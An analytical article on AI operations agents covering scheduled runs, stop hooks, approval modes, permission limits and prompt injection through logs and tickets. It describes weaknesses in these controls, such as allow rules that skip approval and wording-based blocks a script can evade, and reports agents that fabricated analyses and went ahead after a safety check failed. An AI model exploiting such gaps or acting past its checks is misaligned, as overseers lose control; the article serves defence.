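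Language models caused the failures in the oddest row. In the worst case, a malformed character cut a request short, and the resulting error messages went into a file where the next step expected extracts from Wu's notes. The model, which had instructions to find patterns across the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair was a small change that sent error messages to a separate output so that they could no longer mix with the data.

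The heartbeat itself caused another incident. The agent finished a task and wrote a note saying so in HEARTBEAT.md, apparently using it as a scratch file. OpenClaw also loads that file in ordinary conversations, and the note activated the heartbeat rules. For 13 hours the model answered each of Wu's messages with the code word for "nothing needs attention", and the gateway discarded every answer. Wu has since blocked the agent's general file tools from writing to that file, and the system replaces any attempted write with a file that contains only comments. OpenClaw's skip rule treats such a file as empty, so this repair should also stop the heartbeat until a person writes a real checklist.

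Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a failed backup to an external drive. The Mac's security rules denied scheduled jobs access to the drive and also blocked the tools Wu used to look for the cause. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. He went through six wrong explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log. His range does not quite cover all his cases, since he also describes a nine-hour total outage and a group of 67 checks that tested nothing "for months".

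People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow or missing digest. Automated tests caught almost none, partly because the study didn't count a failure as silent if a test caught it at once. A more informative review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two, while the checks Wu added afterwards would block 13 from recurring.

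These figures cover eight weeks of one system on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification, though the records are public and others could do so. The study also omits any failure that was still undetected when it ended, so it gives little evidence of how long the worst ones last. The system is a personal assistant with no on-call rota, and a company would probably notice some of these faults sooner.

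The pattern is still relevant to companies, because most of Wu's system consists of bounded jobs on timers. Its longest silences all came from the parts around the runs, such as the scheduler, the permissions and the route by which messages reach a person, rather than from a model that failed to stop. The relay between CloudWatch and Amazon's agent is one such part, as is the account whose expired authentication stops Microsoft's triage agent.

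### What a persistent loop would add

The best argument for persistent agents is that they might catch problems that grow slowly. Suppose a checkout page takes 400 milliseconds to load, slows by 2% a week, and triggers an alert at 800 milliseconds. It will take about 35 weeks to trigger the alert, and no single week will look unusual. An agent that had followed the page all along might notice the drift months earlier.

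But the agent would have to remember the early figures, and a persistent loop repeatedly condenses its history. A summary written in March may well describe checkout speed as normal. A scheduled run can find the drift more easily by querying the monitoring system for the last 13 weeks of measurements, which show a rise of 29%. Summarizing doesn't degrade these raw records, and the run needs no memory of its own, only an instruction to compare this week with the last quarter. The weakness is that someone has to think of that comparison. A model that had watched everything might connect a small change on Tuesday with a complaint on Thursday that nobody would have thought to query together.

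Continuity also helps during a long incident, when the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. Scheduled runs can get most of this continuity from notes or by resuming an earlier conversation, as AWS allows with finished investigations. But shared history can also cause errors. In one of Wu's incidents, an automatic warning had gone into the same conversation as his own messages. When he asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. A fresh session would not have contained the warning.

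A heartbeat's remaining advantage is speed in cases that no rule covers. If a fault begins at a random time, the next half-hourly heartbeat comes 15 minutes later on average, and the next nightly run 12 hours later. Shorter intervals reduce this delay but cost more to run.

One advantage of scheduled runs over a persistent loop is that a missed run is easy to detect. If a nightly report has not arrived by six in the morning, a few lines of code can page someone. OpenClaw loses this advantage by default because it hides replies that report nothing wrong, so a working agent and a dead one look the same to the owner. The owner can easily change the setting, but someone who receives 48 of these replies a day will soon stop reading them. It is better to send them to a program that pages someone when one fails to arrive. Wu now does something similar for his monitoring script. The script regularly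 updates a file, and a separate job checks the file's age.

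## How a run ends and how success is judged

A missing nightly report reveals that something went wrong. A report that arrives on time shows only that a run ended, and a run can end in at least five ways:

- The agent gives a final answer, which amounts to declaring itself done.
- A check outside the agent accepts that answer.
- A budget runs out, such as the turn budget, the largest number of model steps allowed in one run.
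- A person stops the run.
- The incident closes elsewhere, for example because an engineer fixed the fault by hand.

Operators need to be able to tell afterwards how a run ended. Docker, whose software packages and runs programs, gives developers one event when a model finishes responding and another when a run reaches its step limit, so a developer can have the second event page a person. If a product records both as "completed", a run that reached its limit looks like one that succeeded.

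An incident that is closed outside the agent can also leave a misleading record. Azure SRE Agent checks every two minutes whether an alert has been resolved or closed and, when it has, writes a summary of the root cause, according to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts*. The summary is useful if an engineer has just rolled back a bad release. But an alert about slow checkouts can also clear because traffic fell overnight, and the summary may then describe a cause that nobody has confirmed.

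### Checks that can send an agent back to work

Azure SRE Agent lets customers attach a check, called a Stop hook, to the moment when the agent is about to return its final answer. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* and the tutorial Microsoft's *Configure Agent Hooks (API)* describe how it works:

1. The software holds the answer back and passes it to the hook, along with the current turn, the turn budget and the location of a transcript.
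2. The hook accepts the answer, or rejects it and gives a reason.
3. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to the conversation as if the user had written it, and the agent goes back to work.
4. When the agent produces another answer, the hook checks again.

The hook can be a prompt that a model uses to judge the answer, or a bash or Python script. By default, a prompt hook can reject an answer up to three times, and customers can set this limit from 1 to 25. After the last rejection, the software forces the agent to stop. Script hooks have no such limit, and Microsoft warns that a script that always rejects will keep the agent looping until its turn budget runs out.

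In Microsoft's sample data, a run is on turn 5 of 50. If the agent gave its first answer on that turn and each retry took one turn, a faulty script that kept rejecting answers could use up the other 45 turns, nine times as many as the first answer took. Microsoft also provides a script that stops rejecting answers on turn 49, which would still allow 44 rejections. The main advantage of that script is that the run ends with an answer. A customer could easily write a stricter one that accepts any answer after turn 15.

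An answer can also get past a hook without satisfying it. A prompt hook stops blocking answers once it reaches its limit, so the user may receive an answer that the hook has just rejected. If a script crashes or the judging model's reply is malformed, the answer passes by default. If a script rejects an answer but gives only blank spaces as its reason, the run ends as if the check had passed, which Microsoft lists as a known defect. A hook on the main agent checks that agent's final answer but not the answers of its child agents.

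Even a hook that works perfectly checks only what its author asked for. *Agent Hooks*, a Microsoft blog post (Suri, 2026), presents a hook for an application whose database had run out of connections. Its prompt requires the agent's answer to name a specific root cause, give at least one measurement and list steps with real resource names or commands. In the demonstration, the hook rejected the agent's first analysis as too shallow. The agent gathered more data and reported 83 active connections and a 95th-percentile latency of 847 milliseconds, meaning 95% of requests were faster. It then restarted the database, and latency fell to about 120 milliseconds.

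The hook improved the report, but its prompt did not require latency to have fallen. That requirement was in the agent's own instructions, which told it to measure again after any repair. A customer could move that requirement into the hook, since a prompt hook can search the transcript and reject any answer with no measurement after the restart.

Suri treats the restart as the correct repair, and it may be, if the stale connections were a one-off. A month later, Suri's *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (2026) listed a leaked connection that exhausts the pool among the problems that persist until someone fixes them. A program that leaks connections would exhaust the pool again after the restart. Shortly after the restart, latency would be about 120 milliseconds whether or not the program had a leak.

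### A restart, a rollback and three tests of success

The same difficulty arises with the payment service whose new release keeps data in a cache that never empties. Suppose, using invented figures, that latency passes its limit four hours after the program starts. The release goes out at 09:00 and the alert fires at 13:00. The agent acts at 13:10, and latency is normal by 13:12. By then 6,000 orders are waiting for payment. The backlog shrinks by 200 orders a minute, so it takes 30 minutes to clear.

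A restart and a rollback to the previous release both lower latency, but only the rollback removes the fault. Zhao and colleagues say that even after a rollback, recovery is complete only when the service's targets and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable state. They add that a successful reply to a command does not show that the service recovered.

| Success test | After a restart | After a rollback |
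|---|---|---|
| The command succeeded | Success at 13:10 | Success at 13:10 |
| Latency is under its limit | Success at 13:12 | Success at 13:12 |
| The faulty release is gone, and service targets and queues are normal | No success, so the agent must roll back or page a person | Success at 13:42 |
| When the alert returns | At 17:10, then about every four hours | It does not return |

Under either of the first two tests, an agent that always restarts the program reports success every time, even though the alert fires six times in the first 24 hours. The command test is the weaker one because it would pass even if the restart had not reduced latency.

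The third test needs both of its parts because, after a restart, targets and queues would also look normal at 13:42 and stay normal for more than three hours. A run that cannot identify the cause could check whether memory is still climbing, or a later run could repeat the check after waiting longer than the fault took to appear. The gap between the release and the first alert suggests how long the fault took.

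The service target also has to cover a short period. If the lunchtime failures used up the whole allowance under the shop's 30-day checkout target, the service would miss that target for weeks, however well it was working, and a run that waited for the service to meet it would exceed any sensible budget. Checkouts over the last 15 minutes are a better measure of whether the repair worked.

The agent does not always need the exact cause before it acts. If the evidence fits both the cache and a memory leak in a library that arrived with the same release, a rollback removes either one. If the evidence fits both the release and an unusual kind of customer request, a rollback may achieve nothing. Zhao and colleagues want the agent to base its decision to stop on evidence that separates the explanations, and they count a well-judged escalation as correct when such evidence is missing. Suri's hook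 works against this because it requires a single, exact failure mechanism. It would probably reject an honest answer with two possible causes, like the one the Kiro team's engineer found good enough to act on, and push the agent to pick one.

### When the alert comes back

A returning alert is readily available evidence that a repair did not hold, but an agent's rules for grouping alerts can hide it. By default, Azure SRE Agent reopens an investigation if the alert returns within three hours of the investigation closing, and starts a new one after that. Customers can set this window to anything from 1 to 24 hours. The payment alert returns almost four hours after latency recovers, so under the default each of the six alerts would get its own investigation, and each investigation would end in apparent success. Microsoft also counts how many incidents the agent mitigated and how many a person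 did, so the dashboard would presumably show six mitigated by the agent. With a six-hour window, the agent would reopen the first investigation, which records its earlier restart.

It is hard to say in general whether a repeated alert comes from the same problem. In one of Microsoft's tests, with the grouping window set to one hour, an alert about high processor use resolved at 12:05 and fired again at 15:37. Microsoft writes that the agent "correctly treated them as separate incidents" but, shortly afterwards, that the window was too short. For the most critical alerts, Microsoft recommends turning grouping off, because a repeat probably means the first repair failed.

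Grouping alerts can also hide a problem that has come back. In Suri's post on Azure Monitor, a wrong password cut an application off from Redis, a data store. The agent found the error and restored the correct password, and all seven alerts, spread over 35 minutes, went into one investigation. Some repeat alerts can come from errors already fixed. The alert rule searched the last 15 minutes of logs every five minutes, so it could match old errors for up to 15 minutes after the repair. But when any alert joins an open investigation, the software only raises a counter, without starting a new investigation or notifying anyone. If the payment alert were still open at 17:10, the second alert could join it, and no agent or person would be working on the slow checkouts.

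An Azure Monitor setting partly determines whether an alert stays open, by resolving it automatically when the condition clears. Suri recommends turning the setting off for faults that persist until someone repairs them, and on for brief faults that clear by themselves. The advice makes sense for a known fault, but the customer has to choose the setting before the fault occurs, and slow checkouts could come from either kind.

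Zhao and colleagues list recurrence rate as a measure of whether an organisation learned from an incident, and recovery and side effects as measures of the repair itself. In the payment example, five of the restarting agent's six incidents would be repeats of the first, but its success rate by the latency test would be 100%, so a team that tracked only that rate would think the agent was doing well.

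### Limits on work that repeats

A turn budget ends one run, but a schedule can start another soon afterwards, so recurring work needs its own limits. According to Microsoft, customers can give a scheduled task in Azure SRE Agent an end date and a maximum number of runs. Microsoft also warns customers who schedule a task to run more often than every 30 minutes for longer than a day, but they can ignore the warning.

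A limit on the number of runs does not by itself limit the cost. In *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent*, a post on Microsoft's blog, dchelupati (2026) points out that a check every two minutes runs 720 times a day and mostly finds nothing. Scheduled runs can also share one conversation, as OpenClaw's heartbeats do, and the agent rereads it every time. Suppose an hourly check adds 5,000 tokens to that conversation. After a week, the 168th run would read 840,000 tokens, and all the runs together would have read about 71 million, compared with 840,000 if each run had started a new conversation. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the software would have to shorten such a long conversation and cached text is cheaper to reread. dchelupati recommends a new conversation for each run, which makes the cost predictable but gives up the context of earlier runs.

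The outermost limit is a monthly cap on the agent's active work, which Microsoft lets customers set between 500 and 1,000,000 Azure Agent Units. An agent that reaches the cap stops working until the next month unless the customer raises the cap, which takes effect immediately. The fixed charge continues while the agent is stopped.

One cap covers all of the agent's work, so a wasteful schedule can use up the money meant for incidents. Microsoft estimates that a quick question costs about 3.8 units with Claude Opus 4.6. If a check ran every two minutes and used that much each time, it would reach the lowest cap after about 130 runs. With a midnight start on the first of the month, the agent would become unavailable, even for alerts, before 04:30, and the customer would still pay the fixed charge for the rest of the month.

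A budget alert may arrive too late. Microsoft notes that cost management tools usually work from billing data, while an agent caught in a retry loop keeps spending until the next evaluation. A cap stops the agent's useful work along with its spending, so customers need an early warning too.

When a limit is exceeded, Lens, a tool for managing Kubernetes, instead skips the task, notifies the customer and leaves the task scheduled for its next time, according to Lens' *Scheduled Operations*. Lens also prevents a scheduled task from creating or deleting other tasks, so a run cannot extend its own schedule. This rule applies inside scheduled tasks, so someone chatting with the agent could presumably still ask for a task that never ends.

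### Tasks with an end and tasks without one

Certificate renewal is among the easiest operations tasks to check. A certificate is a file that proves a website's identity to browsers, and it expires on a fixed date. After the renewal, a few lines of code can connect to the site as a browser would and read the new date. Reading the date from the file on the server's disk is not reliable, because some servers keep using the old certificate until they reload. Restoring a service can also be checked, but the payment example shows that choosing the test takes more care.

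A goal such as "Keep our cloud costs reasonable" is never finished. Microsoft suggests a scheduled task that compares today's rate of spending with the seven-day average and flags any group of resources where spending rose by more than 20%. Each run ends with a list, possibly empty, that a person can check against the bill. In another example, Microsoft describes the agent as checking for savings "continuously", although the scans run on a schedule.

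The schedule makes the work checkable by replacing the original goal with a narrower one. If costs rise by 2% a day, spending stays about 8% above the average of the previous seven days, so the task never flags it, even though costs are 81% higher after 30 days. A sudden, lasting rise of 25% would be flagged for two days, but by the third the average would have risen enough that the task no longer flagged it. All of these runs would end successfully. A monthly limit in dollars would catch both problems, but somebody would have to choose the number, which means deciding what "reasonable" meant in the original goal.

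Microsoft similarly turns alert maintenance into a task that can be finished, with a weekly report on every rule that fired more than three times. The report is meant to identify rules that keep firing for the same root cause and recommend a permanent fix. It would catch the payment alert, but perhaps not until days after the release, whereas the counter from the disk example would page a person at the fourth alert, at 01:30 on the first night.

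End dates don't suit this kind of work well, because the goal continues after the schedule stops. A daily certificate check limited to 365 runs ends after a year, but certificates keep expiring. Microsoft's dashboard shows the task as "Ended", the same status it would give a check on a finished migration. An end date is still worth setting if a named person decides that day whether to renew the task, with a reminder before the last run.

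## What the agents may do alone and when they must ask a person

When a person renews a scheduled task each year, they decide only that the agent may keep running. Three other controls determine what it may do in each run. Access determines which systems the agent's account can read or change. Approval determines which of those changes must wait for a person. Blocks make the software refuse certain commands even if a person agrees to them.

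An operator might want all three controls for the disk-cleaning agent. Its identity could have write access to one server but not to the backup store. It could delete old logs without asking but need approval to stop a program. The software could refuse any command that erases a whole disk. If a tired engineer approved such a command, the software would still refuse it, and if the agent found a disk-erasing command that the block didn't cover, it still couldn't erase the backups. Limiting access is the most reliable control because it works the same way whichever command the agent tries. It is also the least precise, since an identity that can delete last year's logs can usually delete yesterday's.

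### How Azure SRE Agent combines the controls

A new Azure SRE Agent has Reader access, so it can look at the customer's resources but not change them. The customer adds write access by assigning roles to the agent's identity. Microsoft advises granting write access to a single resource at first, to a resource group (a named set of resources) in production, and to a whole subscription only for development and testing. The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its roles allow. If it had permission to assign roles, it could widen its own access, so customers have good reason to withhold that permission.

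Customers also choose between two run modes. In review mode, the agent proposes a change, such as restarting an application, and waits for someone to select Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. In both modes, the agent runs read-only commands immediately if it has permission. If it lacks a permission, it asks a user to lend theirs for that action, so even an autonomous agent may have to wait overnight for someone to respond.

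In both modes, the agent refuses delete and remove commands, and every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It also leaves alone any resource the customer has put under a read-only lock.

In Review mode, Microsoft shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an e-mail, post in Microsoft Teams or query an outside source without asking, guided by its own reasoning and the customer's instructions. It must therefore ask before a restart that interrupts a service for under a minute, but not before sending an e-mail, which can't be taken back. Customers who want a check on messages have to add it themselves, using hooks or tool access policies, which are rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools.

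These extra rules interact with the run mode in ways that are easy to get wrong. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the software checks a tool call in this order:

1. Hooks can check a tool call as well as a final answer. They can allow the call, deny it or send it to a person. A hook that allows the call skips every later check.
2. Tool access policies allow, deny or ask about the call according to the tool's name and, for some tools, the command inside it.
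3. Some tools request approval by default.
4. The run mode settles any request for approval that comes from a policy or a default. Review mode passes it to a person, and autonomous mode grants it automatically.

A customer who writes the policy "ask before deployments" and later switches the agent to autonomous mode will never be asked for approval. A script hook that requests approval pauses the agent in either mode. A prompt hook cannot request approval, and Microsoft warns that trying to make it do so lets the call through.

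An allow rule runs a tool at once, even in review mode. Only administrators of the agent may approve actions, but any user may add an allow rule for a single conversation. Microsoft intends this for tools that the user has already checked, or for an on-call engineer who needs a temporary override. Read literally, these rules would let an engineer who cannot approve a restart add an allow rule that makes approval unnecessary. The software may well check the user's role at some other point, but a customer who relies on administrators' approval should test this. A global deny rule still blocks a tool after a user adds an allow rule for it, though an administrator's hook can override the deny rule.

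Blocking commands by their wording is weak protection. Microsoft calls its own sample list of dangerous commands "not a security boundary", because it catches only the spellings its author thought of. For enforcement that has to hold, Microsoft recommends tool access policies, but those can match wording too. For example, a policy written for the command-line tools does not cover Python, so a script could send Azure the same request. Denying a whole tool is more reliable, and giving the agent an identity with limited permissions is more reliable still, because Azure then refuses the request whichever tool sends it.

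### A default that changed

Customers set the run mode separately for each incident response plan. Microsoft's documentation has given different defaults at different times.

| Documentation from | Default for incident response plans | Agent-wide mode |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Approval for any action on the customer's behalf | One of three modes, including read-only |
| March 2026 | Review | A ceiling on every plan and task, initially review |
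| May 2026 | Autonomous | |
| June 2026 | Autonomous | A fallback where a plan has no mode of its own, initially review |

The March version contradicted itself. Microsoft wrote that an agent-wide setting of review allowed "Review only", but also that most teams kept that setting while setting trusted triggers to autonomous. By 14 June the agent-wide setting had changed from an upper limit to a fallback, which removed this contradiction but introduced another. Microsoft still described review as "the default mode" above a table that gave autonomous as the default for response plans.

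The table is more likely to be right, because the Microsoft tutorial on setting up a plan and Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans*, both from May, also mark autonomous as the default. A customer who created a plan in mid-2026 and left the setting alone probably got an autonomous agent. The product may have changed between March and May, or the March description may have been wrong from the start. Customers can be sure only by opening each plan and checking its mode.

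The autonomous default has little effect at first, because a new agent has only Reader access and must ask to borrow the permission for a repair. Suppose a team creates a plan for the payment service and leaves it on autonomous. For two weeks the agent asks before every repair, and the team reasonably concludes that it always will. Then somebody gives it write access to the payment service to stop the requests. At the next alert the agent restarts the service without asking, although nobody chose autonomous mode. Customers must click an icon beside the option to read Microsoft's notice about the risks of autonomous mode and their responsibilities.

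Microsoft's advice is more cautious than its default. It recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomous mode for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. The engineers who build the agent are stricter still. In an account of the agent's first year in production, Microsoft describes their current rule as "every mutation requires human approval", with reads allowed without approval and deletes blocked.

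### Kiro's read-only accounts and AWS's approved changes

The Kiro team avoids most of these settings by giving its triage agent read-only credentials for the AWS accounts it investigates. The agent can't use them to restart a server, even if someone picks the wrong run mode or forgets a rule. The 3.1% of tool calls that are not reads probably go to the ticket system, Slack and code review, which Somarouthu lists among the agent's tools. A wrong ticket can still wake another team unnecessarily.

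The credentials are better evidence about safety than the 96.9% share of reads, because an agent that read 31 log files before each deletion would have the same share.

AWS sold its DevOps Agent with similar limits until August 2026. In June, AWS stated that the agent's tools could not change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. Each Agent Space has its own identity, and AWS advises customers never to share one between production and development. The agent gets a view-only policy for Kubernetes clusters.

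On 25 August AWS added "directed actions", which do change resources. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested them three days later. An administrator first gives the agent a second identity for making changes and then switches the feature on. After that, what the agent can do with any one approval is roughly

(what the identity permits) ∩ (AWS's list of supported actions) ∩ (the approved operation) − (operations AWS always refuses)

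The sign ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The first set can be very large. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the ready-made policy for this identity, permits every action on every resource except in nine services that deal with accounts and identities. Takayama found this rather broad, but the agent never holds all these permissions at once. After each approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the operation and resources the operator approved.

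Takayama tested the agent on two faults. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and wrote a repair plan, but it could not carry out the plan because adding a firewall rule was not on AWS's list, even though the identity had permission to do so. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and created the route, and the application recovered.

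AWS refuses some operations even after approval. The agent will not delete resources such as servers, databases or storage buckets, so operators must do that with their own credentials. It will not change permissions boundaries, which cap what an identity can do. It also will not start a server or program that has its own identity, because the agent could then use permissions it does not have itself.

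| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent | Kiro team's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its identity can change | Nothing at first, then whatever roles the customer adds | Nothing at first, then up to nearly everything outside accounts and identities | Nothing in the AWS accounts it investigates |
| What needs approval | Azure changes in review mode | Every change, every time | Whatever the team chooses among the calls that are not reads |
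| What the software refuses | Deletions, Key Vault commands, changes to locked resources | Deletions, permissions boundaries, handing on an identity, anything off AWS's list | |

AWS has also published a way to approve repairs through code review, though this is slower than pressing a button when a service is down. According to AWS, the DevOps Agent's repair plan goes to Kiro's command-line program, which edits the files that define the customer's systems and opens a pull request. A developer reads and merges it, and the usual deployment software makes the change. The reviewer sees the exact lines that will change, and because the repair is in the code, the next release does not undo it.

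### Separate readers and writers, and changes that can be undone

Researchers have tried to build the division between reading and writing into the agent itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, split an operations agent into four parts:

- The Observer plans the investigation and keeps track of the hypotheses, but cannot run any command.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes, using only commands on a whitelist, and can have the Probe check the state of the system first.
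- The Compressor shortens the raw output of both and is the Observer's only source of information about the system.

For the slow payment service, the Observer would send the Probe for traces, memory figures and deployment records. The Observer would call the Executor only after deciding that a faulty release was the cause, and the Executor might check that the release is still running before rolling it back. If the Probe's model went wrong while reading logs, it could not change anything.

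Yang and colleagues contrast this with STRATUS, an earlier system of several agents, which they criticise for tying reasoning too closely to execution. STRATUS is a competitor, so their criticism calls for some caution. Their own design also has a weakness, because the Observer chooses both what to look at and when to act. If it is mistaken, it can still order a whitelisted command against the wrong service. The whitelist limits which mistakes are possible, and the check before acting catches some of them. Their main results measure how many test problems the system solves, not how many harmful actions the separation prevented.

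Another approach is to let the agent act alone only when somebody can reverse the action. This requires software that records the earlier state, stores the command that restores it, and detects in time that the change has made things worse. A rollback to the previous release is usually reversible because the newer release still exists. Deleting old logs to free disk space is not, though moving them to another disk would be. A restart cannot be reversed either, but its harm normally ends within a minute or so.

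AWS says that its agent's repair plans include steps to check the result and to revert the change if needed. The blocks on deletion can prevent a reversal, since undoing the creation of something means deleting it. An Azure agent that adds a second server during a traffic peak cannot remove it afterwards, so a person has to remove it or the customer keeps paying for it. The block is still sensible, because a mistaken deletion often cannot be undone.

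### From the alert to the person who answers

Microsoft gives an example of an escalation in review mode. At 3:47 a.m. PagerDuty raises an alert about high memory use in an application. The agent acknowledges the incident and investigates. It finds memory at 94% and climbing since 1:30, no recent release, and a record that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It posts this evidence to the incident's thread and recommends a restart, with Approve and Deny buttons. Someone approves, the agent restarts the application, memory falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

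The message is short and includes its evidence, which suits a reader who has just woken up. But it leaves out how long the application could run without a restart, which the reader needs to know to decide whether to get up and investigate.

Only an administrator of the agent can approve its repairs. In one Microsoft example, an engineer with the Standard User role asks for a fix, and the agent drafts a plan but cannot carry it out until a manager with the administrator role approves. In another, a junior engineer asks why an application has lost its connection to storage, and the agent finds an invalid setting and sends a repair plan for approval. This is ordinary supervision during office hours, but at night it may mean waking an administrator as well as the engineer on call. Making everyone on the rota an administrator avoids this, but also lets all of them change the agent's settings.

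Microsoft's example doesn't cover what happens if nobody answers the agent. Paging systems usually stop calling people once an incident is acknowledged, on the assumption that someone is dealing with it. If the agent acknowledges the page and then waits for a reply while everyone is asleep, the calls stop but the fault remains, and the application may run out of memory before morning. The customer could have the agent leave the page unacknowledged until a person replies. Alternatively, a timer in ordinary code could page someone if no reply comes, like the one that pages someone when a disk clean-up fails.

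AWS's agent pauses for approval before making a change. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the software sending an approval request and resuming the run when a decision comes back, either APPROVED or REJECTED. If nobody answers, no decision comes back, so here too the customer needs a timer. According to AWS, Teams notifications are one-way, with a button that opens the investigation, so an engineer who sees one on a phone cannot reply in Teams. Slack has worked in both directions since September 2026. AWS's *Document history* also records that, since 31 August, people can send a message to an investigation while it is running, so an engineer can correct the agent before it proposes anything.

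Some approval requests cannot reach a person. Azure SRE Agent can launch child agents for parts of a task, which work in the parent's run mode but cannot pause to ask anyone. If a hook requires approval before a child runs a command, the software blocks the command, according to Microsoft. If the hook requires approval after the command has run, the software withholds the result and tells the child to try another approach. A child that had restarted a service under such a hook would not receive confirmation that the restart worked, and might well restart the service again by another route. Hooks that require approval for changes should therefore run before the command. They also have to be set for the whole installation or on the child itself, because a child does not inherit hooks set only on its parent.

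ResolveAI, which sells operations agents, has its agent respond to pages before an engineer does. According to the company's announcement of Primary On-call, which Business News This Week carried on 19 November 2026, the agent closes the alerts it can, makes the repairs a team's policies permit, and escalates the remaining alerts to an engineer with its investigation attached. ResolveAI claims that the agent handles up to 80% of paged alerts without escalating. Engineers on a rota that receives ten pages a week would then see as few as two, presumably the hardest.

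ResolveAI keeps the paging system's own timeouts, so if the agent crashes and never responds, the system should page a person. This covers the relay and expired-account failures described earlier, where the agent never starts. It does not cover an agent that accepts a page and wrongly closes it, because the paging system receives a normal response.

Escalations between teams have a different weakness, duplicate tickets, which the Kiro team's shared tracker is meant to prevent. If a session writes its entry in the tracker and then crashes before filing the ticket, the other sessions will see the entry and not file one either. If sessions file first and write the entry afterwards, two can file tickets for the same fault at the same moment. Storing the ticket's number in the entry, and letting an entry without a number expire after a few minutes, would solve most of this. The sessions must also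 recognise that they are looking at the same fault, which is harder when each has described it in its own words.

### Misleading text in logs and tickets

All these agents are at risk of prompt injection, and text in logs, tickets and resource labels can also mislead them if it is outdated or wrong. Developers try to detect planted text, but they put most of their effort into limiting what a misled agent can do.

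In June 2026 AWS listed four safeguards for its agent. Classifiers look for planted instructions, the agent's identity confines it to certain accounts, its tools can change almost nothing, and it cannot edit the journal of its own reasoning and actions. AWS leaves it to customers to connect only data sources they trust, which is hard with logs, since many of them record whatever strangers send to a website. AWS also warns that custom tools may lack the controls on AWS's own tools, and that people with legitimate access to the logs or labels can mislead the agent more easily than outsiders can.

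Directed actions weakened the fourth safeguard two months later. A misleading log line can now lead to a change to the system if a person approves it, and that person reads a summary the agent wrote after reading the same log line. Unless the approver opens the original measurements, the approval is not an independent check and mostly tests whether the summary is coherent.

Microsoft's engineers assume that their agent will eventually do the wrong thing, whether because someone misled it or because it made a mistake, and that controls within its reach will fail. They run its commands in a separate virtual machine that can contact only approved destinations. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, the software supplies credentials for each tool call and discards them afterwards. In the engineers' design, the virtual machine holds only a stand-in credential that works for one call, one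 destination and one operation, and a program outside the machine swaps it for the real one. The engineers are also testing a filter that removes passwords and keys from a tool's output before the model reads it.

These measures don't require anyone to recognise the misleading text, but they also don't stop the agent from making a change that it is allowed to make but shouldn't, such as restarting the right service at the wrong time.

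Through shared memory, a junior user could also teach the agent something that influences an administrator's session a month later, and nobody would connect the two. The engineers address this by letting each user's role determine which memories and tools a session can access or change, and by never letting a request gain authority as it passes through the agent.

### When approval is worth the wait

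Requiring approval makes sense while agents make mistakes that a person would catch, but people are slow and get tired. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. If 300 calls included the same share of calls that do more than read data as at Kiro, about nine would need approval, and at five minutes each the approvals alone would take 45 minutes. Microsoft engineers write that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". A person could approve only the overall plan instead of each action, but the agent can change its plan between any two calls.

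Approval is worth its delay when

p × q × H > d × c

Here p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, q is the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects, and H is the harm a wrong action would do. The delay is d minutes, and each minute of the outage costs c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage loses 100 orders a minute and approval takes 15 minutes, so waiting costs 1,500 orders. One proposal in ten is wrong, and a wrong one loses 20,000 orders. An approver who rejects 80% of the wrong ones saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 1,600 orders on average, which is just worth the wait. A tired approver who rejects only 40% saves 800, and the team would do better to let the agent act. (The formula leaves out good proposals that the approver rejects, which would count against approval too.)

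Microsoft's own advice is inconsistent on when an agent should act alone. Its guidance on run modes recommends review for production incidents, while its page on response plans suggests autonomous mode for the most serious outages and review for milder ones. A serious outage makes waiting more harmful, but it often makes a wrong action more harmful too, so severity alone cannot determine whether the agent should ask first. Restarting one of twenty identical web servers does little harm even if it is a mistake, but restarting the only copy of the orders database could do a great deal, whatever the ticket's priority.

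Approval also matters less for actions that can be undone. If a mistaken rollback only adds five minutes to an outage, the harm H is 500 orders, and the careful approver saves 40 orders on average, too few to justify a 15-minute wait. For a deletion, H may be so large that approval is worth any delay.

Engineers at Microsoft similarly want a separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning, to score each action by the operation, its target and whether the evidence behind it is current. They added the check on evidence partly because their agent once went ahead with a change after one of its safety checks had become unavailable. Low-risk actions would proceed and the rest would wait for a person. This seems to me the most promising of the designs here, but the engineers call it the least settled part of their system and don't report how often the guard, or a tired engineer, lets a bad action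 through.

Teams still have to decide when to give an agent more freedom. Microsoft suggests two to four weeks in review mode, after which customers can switch the patterns they consistently approve to autonomous. That may be enough for common alerts. But an alert that fires twice a week produces only eight approvals in four weeks, and even if all eight proposals were correct, the agent's error rate could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 60 correct proposals in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. The test also depends on the approver paying attention, because someone who approves everything unread will also build up the consistent approvals that lead to autonomous mode.

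ResolveAI's trial is better designed in this respect. The agent works each page and records what it would have done while the existing rota continues, so engineers can grade it against pages whose answers they already know. The agent then takes over only the alert rules where its record is good. But only familiar alerts fire often enough to build up a record, so an alert that fires once a year will rarely qualify.

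## How accurate the agents are, in tests and in production

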